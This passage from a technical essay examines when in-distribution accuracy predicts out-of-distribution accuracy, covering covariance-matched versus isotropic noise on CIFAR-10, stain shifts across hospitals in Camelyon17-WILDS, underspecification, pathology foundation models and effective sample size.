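| Feature 2 only | 0 : 1 | 97.7% | 57.9% | 92.1% |
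| Both features, ridge penalty 0.1 | 1 : 2 | 91.5% | 71.6% | 83.4% |
| Both features, ridge penalty 1 | 1 : 0.4 | 86.0% | 76.9% | 77.7% |
| Feature 1 only | 1 : 0 | 84.1% | 76.0% | 76.0% |

Matched noise preserves the ranking of all five classifiers, while isotropic noise nearly reverses it. Models in real collections also differ in how well they learned the task, which tends to move in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy in the same direction. Mixing the two kinds of variation should produce scatter rather than a clean reversal.

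Ridge regularisation adds a penalty λ‖θ‖² to the training error, which discourages large weights. A classifier needs a large weight to use feature 2, because the feature's values are so small, so the penalty moves weight to feature 1. Independent noise of variance v raises the average squared error of a linear model by exactly v‖θ‖², so ridge regression with λ = v finds the same weights on clean data as ordinary regression would find on infinitely many noisy copies. With a penalty of 1, the classifier in the table is the best possible one for noise of variance 1, but it loses 12.7 points of ID accuracy.

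Miller and colleagues simulated a larger version with 500 features, of which 490 had variance 1/2 and ten had variance 1/200. With noise of variance 1/8, the accuracy of a classifier that made the best use of the ten low-variance features would fall from about 98% to 65%, while that of one that used the other 490 would fall only from about 92% to 89%. (They list 1/8 among their settings, but their description implies a noise variance of 0.49, which would obscure the low-variance features even more.) The logistic and ridge regression models that did well on the noisy data had stronger ridge penalties. Logistic regression with an ℓ1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights and tends to leave only a few nonzero, did badly, perhaps because it concentrated its weight on the low-variance features.

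### The test on CIFAR-10

According to the theory, noise with the same covariance as the images should preserve the trend, and isotropic noise of similar strength should not. Miller and colleagues tested this in the comparison mentioned earlier. On the same CIFAR-10 models, R² was 0.44 with isotropic noise and 0.93 with covariance-matched noise.

The models are the same, so their range of ID accuracies is also the same. This removes the most common objection to comparing R² values, which is that the ranges might differ. A steeper line could still raise R² without any change in scatter, but according to the formula for R², it would have to be about four times as steep to explain the whole difference.

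Severity is harder to rule out as an explanation. Miller and colleagues gave the two kinds of noise the same magnitude, but noise of equal magnitude need not reduce accuracy equally. Matched noise is smooth, because neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to vary together, and ordinary networks tolerate smooth noise better than grainy noise. If isotropic noise moved more of the models towards chance accuracy, that alone could have flattened the trend and scattered the points. A stricter experiment would strengthen the matched noise until both kinds lowered accuracy by the same average amount, and then compare the fits.

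The experiment also differs slightly from the theory, which concerns the covariance within each class. Miller and colleagues instead used noise with the covariance of the CIFAR-10 images as a whole, which includes the differences between classes. In the two-class model, noise with c times this overall covariance turns an ID probit of t into an OOD probit of t/√(1 + c + ct²). For a fixed c, this depends only on t, so using the overall covariance would bend the line without scattering the points.

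### Fine detail as the low-variance feature

In a photograph, the fine detail behaves like feature 2. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, with broad variation at low spatial frequencies and fine detail at high ones. In the Fourier study by Yin and colleagues, the CIFAR-10 images had most of their energy at low frequencies, while Gaussian noise was spread evenly over all frequencies. Isotropic noise is therefore strongest in the fine detail, relative to the image's own variation.

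This matters because fine detail is useful for classification. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet models on photographs with the low frequencies removed, and the models reached about 50% accuracy using detail that is nearly invisible to people. When they added one wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 images, an ordinarily trained network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) credits Tsuzuku and Sato with the same finding in 2019. It adds that later groups studied this by filtering out single frequencies or by measuring how far an image must move along each one before the model's answer changes.

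Noise scatters the points only if models with similar ID accuracy differ in how much they rely on fine detail. Yin and colleagues deliberately built three such models, all Wide ResNets. They trained one behind a filter that passes only low frequencies, another behind a filter that removes only the very lowest frequencies, and a third on noisy images with no filter. The corruption columns show accuracy averaged over the five severities.

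| Network | Clean images | Shot noise | Impulse noise | Fog | Defocus blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low frequencies only | 92.4% | 74.5% | 60.0% | 81.9% | 90.6% |
| Lowest frequencies removed | 93.8% | 53.7% | 36.2% | 88.1% | 74.9% |
| Trained with Gaussian noise | 93.7% | 92.3% | 83.1% | 71.9% | 83.7% |

The first two networks nearly repeat the two-feature example. Neither saw noise in training, and the one with slightly lower ID accuracy does about 21 points better on shot noise. The gap between the second and third is larger, at 39 points, but the third was trained on a similar corruption. These results show that frequency preference can produce scatter of the observed size, but not that the ordinary architectures in the CIFAR-10 collection differ enough in this preference to produce it, because those were not tested with filters in front of them.

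### Do deep networks meet the condition?

The theorem concerns linear classifiers. A deep network is far from linear in its pixels, but its last layer is a linear classifier acting on features that the earlier layers compute, so Kim and colleagues checked the conditions there. For each network, they computed the mean and covariance of these features within each class, on clean CIFAR-10 images and on the Gaussian noise images of CIFAR-10-C. They compared the clean and noisy statistics by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two means point in the same direction or two covariances differ only in scale.

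Across ordinary networks, the similarity averaged 0.69 for means and 0.75 for covariances, so noise changed much more than the scale of the features. Kim and colleagues then used the noisy images to recompute the statistics in the networks' batch normalisation layers, which rescale intermediate values to a standard mean and variance. The similarities rose to about 0.99 and 0.97, and the R² of the accuracy trend rose to 0.99. The R² for the unadapted networks is 0.18 in their table but 0.39 in their text. The theory also predicts the slope of the restored line from the change in scale, and its prediction of 0.751 was close to the fitted slope of 0.758.

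Networks that use layer normalisation, a different way of rescaling, fell in between without any adaptation, with similarities of 0.94 and 0.85 and an R² of 0.56. Alignment and the strength of the trend therefore rise together across several designs, which is better evidence than a single before-and-after comparison.

Cosine similarity is a weak test of the condition, though, because the features with the most variance dominate it. In the two-feature example, isotropic noise of variance 0.1 leaves the covariances with a similarity of 0.996, but the classifier on feature 1 scores 83.0% and the one on feature 2 scores 72.7%, so their order has reversed. A similarity of 0.97 therefore can't rule out the change that, according to the theory, breaks the trend. The close match between predicted and fitted slopes is more convincing, since the calculation doesn't guarantee it.

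The theorem also compares classifiers that share one set of features, whereas each network has its own. Different networks fall on a common line only if their predicted slopes agree. Those slopes had a standard deviation of 0.075 across architectures, and a difference of that size would shift a model with 93% ID accuracy by about 0.11 on the probit scale. That shift is small compared with the scatter on unadapted noise, but the theory doesn't explain why the slopes are so similar.

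### Later theory

The covariance condition is strict because it covers every possible θ. Trained models are a much narrower set and may still follow a trend when the covariance changes shape. LeJeune, Liu and Heckel (2022) prove a result of this kind in *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization* for linear models trained with a ridge penalty on normally distributed inputs, in the limit where the dimension and the number of training examples grow in proportion.

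In this limit, the learned weights are a multiple of the true weights plus random error. The error rate depends only on the balance between the two, so all the models fall on one increasing curve. The amount of training data, the loss function, the strength of the penalty and the level of label noise only move a model along it. If the new source has no directions that were missing from the training data, the curve is

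log tan(π · OOD error) = log tan(π · ID error) + ½ log k

The number k compares the average variance of the new data over all the training directions with its variance in the directions that determine the label. If k is 4, an ID error of 5% becomes 9.8% and one of 10% becomes 18.3%. On these axes the relation is a straight line with slope 1, and the transformation is very close to the probit. The formula thus reproduces the constant loss seen on CIFAR-10.1, which Theorem 1 cannot do, because its line always passes through 50% accuracy on both sources. (The comparison is loose, since CIFAR-10 has ten classes.)

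LeJeune and colleagues also show that with an ℓ1 penalty, the relation holds only when k is 1. They show that a model's logistic or hinge loss, two common training objectives, need not rise and fall together on the two sources even when the error rates do, so a developer should choose between models by accuracy rather than by loss. Different feature spaces also give different curves. When they trained several networks on one set of handwritten digits and tested them on a harder set, each type of network followed its own curve, and the theory fitted all of them well except a ResNet-50.

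Added noise falls outside this theory. LeJeune and colleagues assume that one fixed rule links inputs to labels in both sources, so an input that moves across the boundary changes its label, but a noisy picture of a cat keeps the label "cat" however far the noise moves it. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (2021) analyses the same broad type of shift for models built on random features. Tripuraneni and colleagues wrote a shorter version of that work, and LeJeune and colleagues credit them with an exact linear relation for squared error.

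An older condition, from Mania and Sra, fits the noise case better. They prove that model accuracies fall approximately on a line if accurate models correctly classify most of the examples that weaker models do, and if the chance of such joint outcomes changes little under the shift. In the two-feature example, the weaker classifier is right and the stronger one wrong on 1.9% of clean examples. Matched noise raises this share to 6.0%, and isotropic noise to 32.0%. The condition describes the breakdown accurately, but checking it requires labels from the new source, and a researcher who has those could plot the accuracies directly.

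### Corruptions other than noise

Covariance explains the contrast between two kinds of noise on CIFAR-10 well, but it is much less useful for the other corruptions. There is no reason to expect the covariance of fog to match that of the images, yet fog has one of the cleanest trends. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't predict which real shifts will have a trend, and they say that a fuller theory should explain the difference between fog and Gaussian noise.

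Yin and colleagues found direct evidence that fog's effect on a network depends on more than its spectrum. They created random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency and trained a network on it. The network became more robust to low-frequency noise but worse on fog itself. Its accuracy on fog was 90.9% at the mildest severity, against 96.1% for an ordinary network, and 46.3% against 74.3% at the strongest. Two corruptions with the same spectrum can therefore affect a network very differently, and a theory that describes a shift only by means and covariances cannot distinguish them.

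In the table of filtered networks, frequency preference separates the first two by 16 points on defocus blur, nearly as much as on shot noise. If ordinary CIFAR-10 models differed enough in this preference to scatter on noise, they should also scatter on defocus blur, but defocus blur is one of the eight corruptions with a clean line. Perhaps the models' preferences differ only slightly, and noise magnifies small differences more than blur does. Researchers could test this by measuring every model's sensitivity to each frequency and checking, separately for noise and blur, whether it accounts for the model's distance from the line.

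## What happens when a tissue classifier meets a new hospital?

Images from a new hospital differ from the training images in many ways at once, and nobody has a formula for the differences, whereas a short program defines exactly how noise or fog changes an image. The standard test case for a change of hospital is Camelyon17-WILDS, one of ten datasets that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled in *WILDS* to study shifts that arise in real applications. On this dataset, ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy poorly.

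### Fifty slides from five hospitals

The task is to find breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. A laboratory cuts a thin section from a node, stains it and scans it into a very large digital image, called a slide. According to *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021), the dataset uses 50 slides on which every tumour region is marked, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. Models receive small square patches of these slides, 96 pixels on a side. A patch counts as tumour if at least one pixel of its central 32 × 32 square lies in a tumour region. It counts as normal if that square contains no tumour and at least 20% normal tissue. The outer part of the patch gives context but doesn't affect the label.

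| Part of the dataset | Hospitals | Slides | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | three | 30 | 302,436 |
| ID test | the same three | the same 30 | 33,560 |
| OOD validation | a fourth | 10 | 34,904 |
| OOD test | a fifth | 10 | 85,054 |

About 95% of the patches on a slide are normal, but the dataset has equal numbers of normal and tumour patches, so a model that gives every patch the same answer scores 50%. Accuracy on this balanced set also makes a model look better than it would on whole slides. A model that is right on 90% of tumour patches and 90% of normal ones scores 90% here, but on a slide with 5% tumour patches, about two thirds of the patches it labelled as tumour would be normal.

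The ID test patches come from the same slides as the training patches, so ID accuracy measures performance on new parts of familiar slides. The drop in accuracy at the fifth hospital therefore reflects both new patients and a new laboratory. *A Tool Bottleneck Framework for Clinically-Informed and Interpretable Medical Image Understanding* (2025) reports that the fifth hospital was chosen for its distinct staining and visual style, so it may be a harder test than an average new hospital.

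### How laboratories differ

Unstained tissue is nearly transparent, so laboratories usually colour it with two dyes, haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most of the surrounding material pink. All five hospitals use this pair, known as H&E, yet their slides differ in colour. The shade depends on the staining protocol, how the laboratory fixes the tissue and how thick it cuts the section. Scanners and their settings also affect the colours. *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology*, a 2026 review, lists all these differences and adds that hospitals treat different patients.

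*A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) shows patches of the same tissue types side by side, and those from one Dutch centre in the Camelyon collection are markedly more purple than those from another. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work on similar datasets suggesting that staining is the main source of variation between hospitals.

Comparing a classifier's accuracy at two hospitals can't separate the effect of the stain from that of the scanner or the patients. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* (Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes using a computer to shift the staining of existing images towards measured targets. Any drop in accuracy on the altered images must then come from the simulated stain, since the tissue and the patients are the same.

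### Baseline accuracies and their spread

Koh and colleagues trained models by ERM, the standard method, and repeated each experiment at least three times. Average accuracy was 93.2% on ID patches and 70.3% at the fifth hospital, a drop of 22.9 points. The standard deviations between repeats were 5.2 and 6.4 points, respectively, compared with 0.9 and 1.3 points on the satellite images, which have one of the clearest accuracy trends.

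One standard deviation either side of the average ID accuracy runs from 88.0% to 98.4%. Part of this spread may come from how Koh and colleagues chose their models. They stopped training when accuracy on the fourth hospital was best, which could leave some models well short of their best ID accuracy.

Koh and colleagues also tried three training methods that use the hospital of each training patch:

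| Training method | What it adds | OOD accuracy | Spread between repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | nothing | 70.3% | 6.4 points |
| Group DRO | focuses on the training hospital with the highest loss | 68.4% | 7.3 points |
| IRM | penalises features whose best linear classifier differs between hospitals | 64.2% | 8.1 points |
| CORAL | penalises differences between hospitals in the features' means and covariances | 59.5% | 7.7 points |

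None of them beat ERM. CORAL is the most surprising failure because it directly targets the covariance changes that Miller and colleagues blame for the scatter on noise. But it can only align features across the three training hospitals, and those features may still change at another hospital. The spreads also make the comparison imprecise. With three runs per method, the standard error of the difference between CORAL and ERM would be about 5.8 points, so the measured gap of 10.8 points is less than two standard errors.

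*Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports similar results from a rerun of the same ERM recipe with a DenseNet-121, a common image network. The model scored 96.6% on ID patches but 78.7% and 67.3% on the two held-out hospitals, so its OOD accuracy differed by 11 points between them.

### Models with 95% ID accuracy

Miller and colleagues looked for an accuracy trend on this dataset with the same method they used on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their collection contained 461 trained models. Their main plot shows networks built on ImageNet architectures and random-features models, all trained from scratch with different random seeds. Models with about 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50% to 95%. R² was 0.40, close to the 0.44 for isotropic noise on CIFAR-10.

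A range of 45 points among models with equal ID accuracy is a real failure of prediction, however R² depends on the spread of the collection. Nor is it ordinary sampling error if the patches are independent. With 85,054 independent patches, the 95% confidence interval for a model at 70% would extend only 0.3 points either way. (Patches from one slide resemble each other, so the true interval is wider.)

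The models at the bottom of the range score about 50%, no better than guessing. A model that still separated the two classes would also score about 50% if it labelled nearly every patch from the new hospital as tumour, or nearly every one as normal.

### Which changes restore the trend?

Miller and colleagues then changed the training in several ways and measured R² again. "Averaged" means they trained each model with ten seeds and plotted the mean of the ten accuracies as one point.

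| Training | R², single runs | R², averaged over ten seeds |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, to convergence | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| From scratch, stopped early on ID data | – | 0.77 |
| From scratch, stopped early on separate OOD data | – | 0.46 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| With colour-jitter augmentation | 0.77 | 0.95 |

If the scatter came entirely from independent seed effects on OOD accuracy, averaging ten runs would cut its variance to a tenth and raise R² from 0.40 to 0.87. The measured R² after averaging was 0.39. R² could also stay the same if seeds caused the differences in ID accuracy too, because averaging would then shrink the variation in both accuracies. But Miller and colleagues report that OOD accuracy still varied widely after averaging, so some architectures are consistently better than others at the new hospital, for reasons not reflected in ID accuracy.

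Early stopping, which here means keeping the checkpoint with the best ID accuracy, nearly doubled R², so the later part of training adds much of the scatter. OOD accuracy may fall late in training while ID accuracy hardly changes. Or ID accuracy may fluctuate between passes through the data, so that choosing the best checkpoint removes bad final passes. Miller and colleagues do not establish the mechanism.

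Stopping training based on data from the fourth hospital raised R² only to 0.46. A checkpoint that does well at the fourth hospital may not do well at the fifth, and this rule can also stop models at very different stages of learning the original task. The rule can still give developers what they mainly want, high accuracy at the new hospital, even when ID accuracy predicts it poorly. Koh and colleagues found that across their baselines, choosing models on OOD validation data gave OOD accuracy comparable to or higher than choosing them on ID data.

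Models pretrained on ImageNet photographs had the lowest R² in the table. Their ID accuracies may span a narrower range, which by itself would lower R², but Miller and colleagues also describe the variation in OOD accuracy as still extremely high. This rules out a lack of good general visual features as the only problem. Photographs of animals and vehicles don't show the same tissue in two stains, so a network can't learn from them that the difference is irrelevant.

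Colour-jitter augmentation randomly changes the colours of each training patch. Miller and colleagues used a version designed to imitate the visual differences between hospitals. It considerably raised average OOD accuracy and increased R² to 0.77. Averaging over seeds then raised R² to 0.95. The formula predicts 0.97 if all the remaining scatter came from independent seed effects, so little of it depended on the architecture. This is the most informative test of the cause, because it changes only how the models treat colour and removes most of the scatter.

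With the augmentation, all the models had relatively high ID accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show whether weaker models would fall on the same line. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the trend extends from simple older methods to the best networks. The narrow range of accuracies does make the high R² more impressive, because the models must lie very close to their line to produce it.

Colour jitter also depends on knowing the kind of shift in advance. Its designers used it in training because they knew that the colour of tissue images varies between laboratories. A developer who doesn't know how new images will differ can't tailor the training in this way.

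### How a change of colour can scatter the models

A small extension of the two-class model shows how reliance on colour could produce a range from 50% to 95%. Suppose a model gives each patch a score and predicts "tumour" if the score is positive. Scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and mean m for tumour patches or −m for normal ones, so ID accuracy is Φ(m). At the new hospital, the change of stain adds the same amount c to every score, whatever the class. Accuracy becomes

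OOD accuracy = ½ Φ(m + c) + ½ Φ(m − c)

A model with 95% ID accuracy has m = 1.64. Its OOD accuracy is 87% if c is 1, 68% if c is 2 and 54% if c is 3. When c is 3, the model still separates the classes as well as before, but it classifies almost every patch as tumour.

How large c is depends on how heavily the model relies on colour. For a linear classifier with weights θ, if the new stain changes the average patch by δ, then c is θᵀδ divided by the standard deviation of the scores. A model with 98% ID accuracy and a c of 2 has 76% accuracy at the new hospital, 11 percentage points lower than a model with 95% ID accuracy and a c of 1. ID accuracy depends only on m, so it can't be used to predict c unless m and c are related.

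In the theorem of Miller and colleagues, the shift is random, so in a high-dimensional space it has only a small component along any given classifier's weights. A new laboratory's stain is not a random shift, because it changes colour, which classifiers rely on. Different cells take up the dyes in different amounts, so colour helps to tell tissue types apart within one hospital.

The same algebra explains why colour jitter works. If training adds δ to each patch, scaled by a random factor with mean zero and variance v, the average squared error of a linear model rises by v(θᵀδ)². Training therefore penalises the sensitivity that produces c. Ridge regularisation penalises all large weights, including useful ones on cell shape, which colour jitter does not penalise.

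This model is only an illustration. If it is right, classifiers with poor OOD accuracy should make nearly all their errors on one class, and moving the decision threshold should recover most of the lost accuracy. Anyone with the trained classifiers and the labels for the fifth hospital could check both predictions.

### Underspecified training

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, offers a general explanation for why models that perform equally well on the training hospitals rely on colour to different degrees. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models with equally good ID accuracy. If these models behave differently on shifted data, OOD accuracy depends on arbitrary details of training, such as the random seed.

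D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural conflict, in which the best possible ID accuracy requires using a misleading feature. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious moles. The marks carry information about the doctor's judgement, so a model that ignored them would lose ID accuracy. Structural conflict should give identically trained models the same defect, whereas underspecification should make their OOD accuracies vary.

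D'Amour and colleagues' clearest medical experiment tests for this variation in models that detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, in photographs of the back of the eye. They took a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further on photographs from the United States and India, repeating this second stage ten times and changing only the random starting point. They tested the ten models on photographs from camera types in the training data and from one new camera type.

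D'Amour and colleagues scored the models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random diseased eye above a random healthy one. The AUCs of the ten models varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set. The larger spread could be due to chance, because scores vary more on small sets and there were only 287 photographs from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard set. They therefore estimated the uncertainty of each spread with the jackknife, a method that recomputes a statistic with part of the data left out each time. The difference between the spreads was 2.47 standard errors, with a one-sided p-value of 0.007.

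They also compared the calibration of two of the models, meaning how closely predicted risks match actual disease rates. The two calibration curves were nearly identical for every familiar camera type but differed markedly for the new camera. A clinic that refers patients above a fixed risk would refer different people depending on which model it received, and tests on the familiar cameras would not reveal the difference.

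The evidence for extra variation is good, but it comes from ten models and one camera. The precaution about sample size was also needed in a parallel experiment on skin conditions, where accuracy varied more between models within some skin types than overall. For one of those groups, with 437 images, chance could easily explain the extra variation (p = 0.29).

### How much of the tissue scatter does it explain?

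Differences in random seed alone can scatter accuracies without hiding a trend. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different seeds. The standard deviation of their accuracies was 0.1 points in-distribution and 2.4 points on strongly pixelated images. On the probit scale, 2.4 points is about 0.09, roughly a ninth of the distance between AlexNet and the best model in the study by Recht and colleagues. A collection of models covering that whole distance could still follow a clear line despite this much scatter.

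On the tissue images, the effect of seeds is about twice as large. The 6.4 points that Koh and colleagues measured between repeats correspond to about 0.19 on the probit scale. But these repeats are weak evidence of underspecification, which is defined for models with equal ID accuracy, because their ID accuracy varied by 5.2 points. Koh and colleagues also didn't find much more variation in OOD than in ID performance on most of their benchmark's datasets. They suggest that training on several sources and selecting models on OOD validation data may have reduced underspecification.

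Miller and colleagues' models at 95% have equal ID accuracy, but they differ in architecture as well as seed, and the differences in OOD accuracy remained after averaging over seeds. Seeds alone therefore can't explain the results for the models trained without jitter. A broader explanation fits much better, in which the training data don't determine how much a model should rely on colour, and the architecture, the length of training and the seed each affect how much it does.

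Structural conflict fits the results less well, because all the models trained with colour jitter had relatively high ID accuracy. Jitter should have lowered that accuracy if it depended on the colour cues that mislead models at the new hospital. Ignoring colour might still lower a model's accuracy on familiar slides by a fraction of a percentage point, but that is small next to the differences at the new hospital.

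Underspecification explains why models with equal ID accuracy can differ in OOD accuracy, but not why they differ so much on tissue and so little on satellite images, where training also leaves much undetermined. The spread is probably large for tissue because colour is useful for classification within a hospital but varies between hospitals. A direct test would be to train, say, 20 architectures with 20 seeds each, keep only models within half a point of each other in ID accuracy, and measure how much of the remaining variance in OOD accuracy is between architectures and how much is between seeds.

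### Pathology foundation models

Developers in 2026 usually build a tissue classifier on a pathology foundation model, a large network pretrained without labels on slides from many organs and laboratories, rather than training one from scratch. The network turns each patch into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the developer trains a small classifier on the embeddings. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* explains why this approach might give better results at new hospitals. The pretraining slides include many stains and scanners, so the embeddings may depend less on either. The paper also describes the evidence as mixed, because an independent clinical benchmark still found appreciable differences in performance between sites.

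The embeddings retain information about the hospital an image came from. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) examined ten public models in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*. Their robustness index takes an image's nearest neighbours among the embeddings and divides the number that share its biological class by the number that come from the same medical centre. If 30 neighbours share the class and 40 share the centre, the index is 0.75. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a later benchmark for prostate cancer, reports that only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1. For all but one model, a classifier could identify an image's centre with 93–99% accuracy.

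These hospital signatures also affect diagnosis. De Jong and colleagues found that errors in cancer type came specifically from images of other classes from the same centre. A patch of one cancer lies close to patches of a different cancer that the same laboratory stained, and the classifier gives it their label.

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) developed this approach into a public benchmark, PathoROB, in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*. It combines three collections of images, with 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres, as *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes. Its version of the index has a maximum of 1. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports these results for 20 models:

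- The index ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, so no model was fully robust.
- Models with more training data tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.692. With only 20 models, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from roughly 0.36 to 0.87.
- Accuracy still dropped between centres after two corrections together, one that standardised the stain in the images and one that removed differences between centres from the embeddings.

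The benchmark also tests what information the embeddings contain. Kömen and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict either the medical centre or the biological class from the embeddings, 20 times on each collection. HealthCapital's *A benchmark for trustworthy clinical AI* reports that, for every model, the classifiers could identify which medical centre most patches came from.

Other studies are more encouraging. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) compared twelve pathology foundation models with ResNets, using eleven realistic image changes and data splits that made training and test images dissimilar. The foundation models were consistently more robust and generalised better than the ResNets. Increasing model size beyond a medium size helped little, and some mid-sized models matched or beat larger ones. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*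 tested seven models on soft tissue tumours with controlled changes of stain and scanner. Several foundation models were fairly robust, especially when the training data included a few slides with varied stains. This agrees with the colour-jitter result of Miller and colleagues, where examples of the variation also made models less sensitive to it.

Developers can also reduce the hospital signature by training an existing model further. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, this raised the average PathoROB index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87 and improved performance on other pathology tasks. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports gains of 0.048 to 0.366, with the largest on the Camelyon images. The models finished near 0.9 regardless of their starting scores. These gains suggest that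 much of the hospital signature comes from how developers train the models and isn't needed for recognising tissue.

*PRISM* (2026) reports worse results from a much harsher test. It trains classifiers on the embeddings of one dataset and applies them to another, which changes the tissue and the task as well as the laboratory. Several models lose most of their ability to tell the classes apart. UNI, for example, has an AUC of 0.442 when it goes from lymph nodes to colorectal polyps, where guessing would give 0.5. The ranking of models also changes with the direction of transfer. CONCH reaches 0.696 from polyps to lymph nodes but only 0.240 from breast to colorectal tissue, while Virchow2 reaches 0.685 and 0.746 on the same two transfers. These results are weak evidence about an ordinary change of hospital, but they suggest that a single number is not enough to describe a model's robustness.

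### Do foundation models follow an accuracy trend?

It is unclear whether anyone has plotted ID against OOD accuracy across pathology foundation models, with one point per model, as Miller and colleagues did for networks trained from scratch. The robustness studies mostly measure how strongly the embeddings reflect the hospital, or how far performance falls. Neither measurement shows whether the model with the best ID accuracy is also the best choice for a new hospital.

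The robustness index can't replace such a plot, because even a clear hospital signature in the embedding does no harm if the classifier gives it no weight. In the two-class model, c is zero whenever the classifier's weights are perpendicular to the change of stain, however large that change is. A faint signature can still do harm if the classifier relies on it, and only three training hospitals provide little evidence about which directions the classifier should ignore.

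The plot would take little compute, because the foundation models stay fixed and only the small classifiers need training. Researchers could train the same linear classifier on each model's embeddings of images from the three Camelyon17-WILDS training hospitals, repeat this with several seeds, and test the classifiers on the other two hospitals. The ID accuracies would probably lie close together, so the deviations in percentage points would matter more than R². Researchers would also have to check whether any of a model's pretraining slides came from the supposedly new hospitals. BIFOLD, an institute involved in PathoROB, notes that developers of new models have begun to publish their PathoROB scores alongside accuracy.

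One could then compare each model's distance from the fitted line with its robustness index. If models with a high index are above the line and those with a low index are below it, hospital signatures are a likely cause of the scatter. If distance and index are unrelated, reducing the signature may raise the index without making OOD accuracy easier to predict.

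## Does the scatter come from having too few independent slides?

Models' OOD accuracies can also scatter because the test set is too small to measure them precisely. The fifth hospital in Camelyon17-WILDS supplies 85,054 test patches, but they come from only ten slides. Patches from one slide show the same piece of lymph node, so a model that fails on one patch will probably fail on many others like it. Miller and colleagues suggest the small number of slides as a possible cause of the wide variation in OOD accuracy.

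The patches are even more alike because Koh and colleagues cut them by moving a 96-pixel window across each slide in steps of 32 pixels. Neighbouring patches therefore share two thirds of their pixels, although the central squares that determine their labels don't overlap.

### How many independent patches are ten slides worth?

The effective sample size is the number of independent examples that would give the same precision as a larger set of correlated ones. For n examples in equal groups of m, it is

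effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the within-group correlation, the share of the total variance that lies between groups. If ρ is 0, every patch counts as a separate example, and if ρ is 1, all the patches from a slide count as one. The denominator is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's 1965 work on surveys.

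For the tissue images, ρ is the correlation between patches from the same slide in whether a model classifies them correctly. The average slide at the fifth hospital has about 8,505 patches. We don't know ρ, but even a value of 0.05 would give a design effect of 426.

| Assumed ρ | Independent patches | Standard error at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85,054 | 0.1 points |
| 0.01 | 989 | 1.0 points |
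| 0.05 | 200 | 2.1 points |
| 0.2 | 50 | 4.2 points |
| 1 | 10 | 9.5 points |

Such a small correlation matters because the groups are so large. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example of 600 segments of brain recordings, 20 from each person, with a correlation of 0.6. Their effective sample size is only about 48, smaller by a factor of 12. Cutting more patches from the same slides would hardly help, because the effective sample size can't exceed the number of slides divided by ρ. With a ρ of 0.05, that limit is 200.

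One measurement suggests that a ρ of 0.05 is not too high. *Aligning Cellular Sheaves with Classifier Attention for Interpretable Weakly-Supervised Pathology Localization* (2026) tests how well a model's attention map separates tumour from normal tissue within each of 44 Camelyon17 slides. The AUC averaged 0.955, with a standard deviation of 0.099 between slides. If accuracy averaged 90% and also had a standard deviation of about ten points between slides, ρ would be 0.1² / (0.9 × 0.1), or 0.11, and the test set would estimate accuracy about as precisely as 90 independent patches. AUC and accuracy are different scores, so this is only a rough guide.

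Slides with larger tumours supply more patches. If one slide held half the patches and the other nine shared the rest equally, a ρ of 0.05 would leave 72 independent patches instead of 200.

Evaluators can avoid assuming a correlation by resampling whole groups. In *Evidence Field for Histopathology*, Siddique, Siddique and colleagues (2026) report that the patches from the fifth hospital come from nine patients. They resampled the patients 2,000 times, keeping each patient's patches together, and recomputed the AUC each time. For three averaged ResNet-18 networks, the AUC was 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.50 to 0.85. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes an alternative that calculates the standard error directly from how similarly a model scores on examples in the same group.

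### When do shared slides scatter the models?

All the models are tested on the same ten slides, so imprecise accuracies don't necessarily lead to scatter. A slide that is hard for every model lowers every accuracy, which moves the line down without spreading the points around it. Having few slides produces scatter only when the models fail on different slides.

A comparison by Siddique and colleagues illustrates the difference. They also tested a small classifier of their own design, which had an AUC of 0.95 at the fifth hospital. When they used the same random draws of patients for both classifiers, its advantage over the ResNets had a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.43. Nine patients therefore leave the ResNets' own AUC very uncertain but still separate them from a much better model. (Siddique and colleagues tried four versions of their own classifier and one of each rival, and intervals based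 on nine patients are themselves imprecise.)

Small differences are harder to establish. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of questions about industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule and a measured ρ of about 0.9. The whole set provides as much information as about 130 independent questions, and it can't distinguish three leading language models whose scores are within one point of each other.

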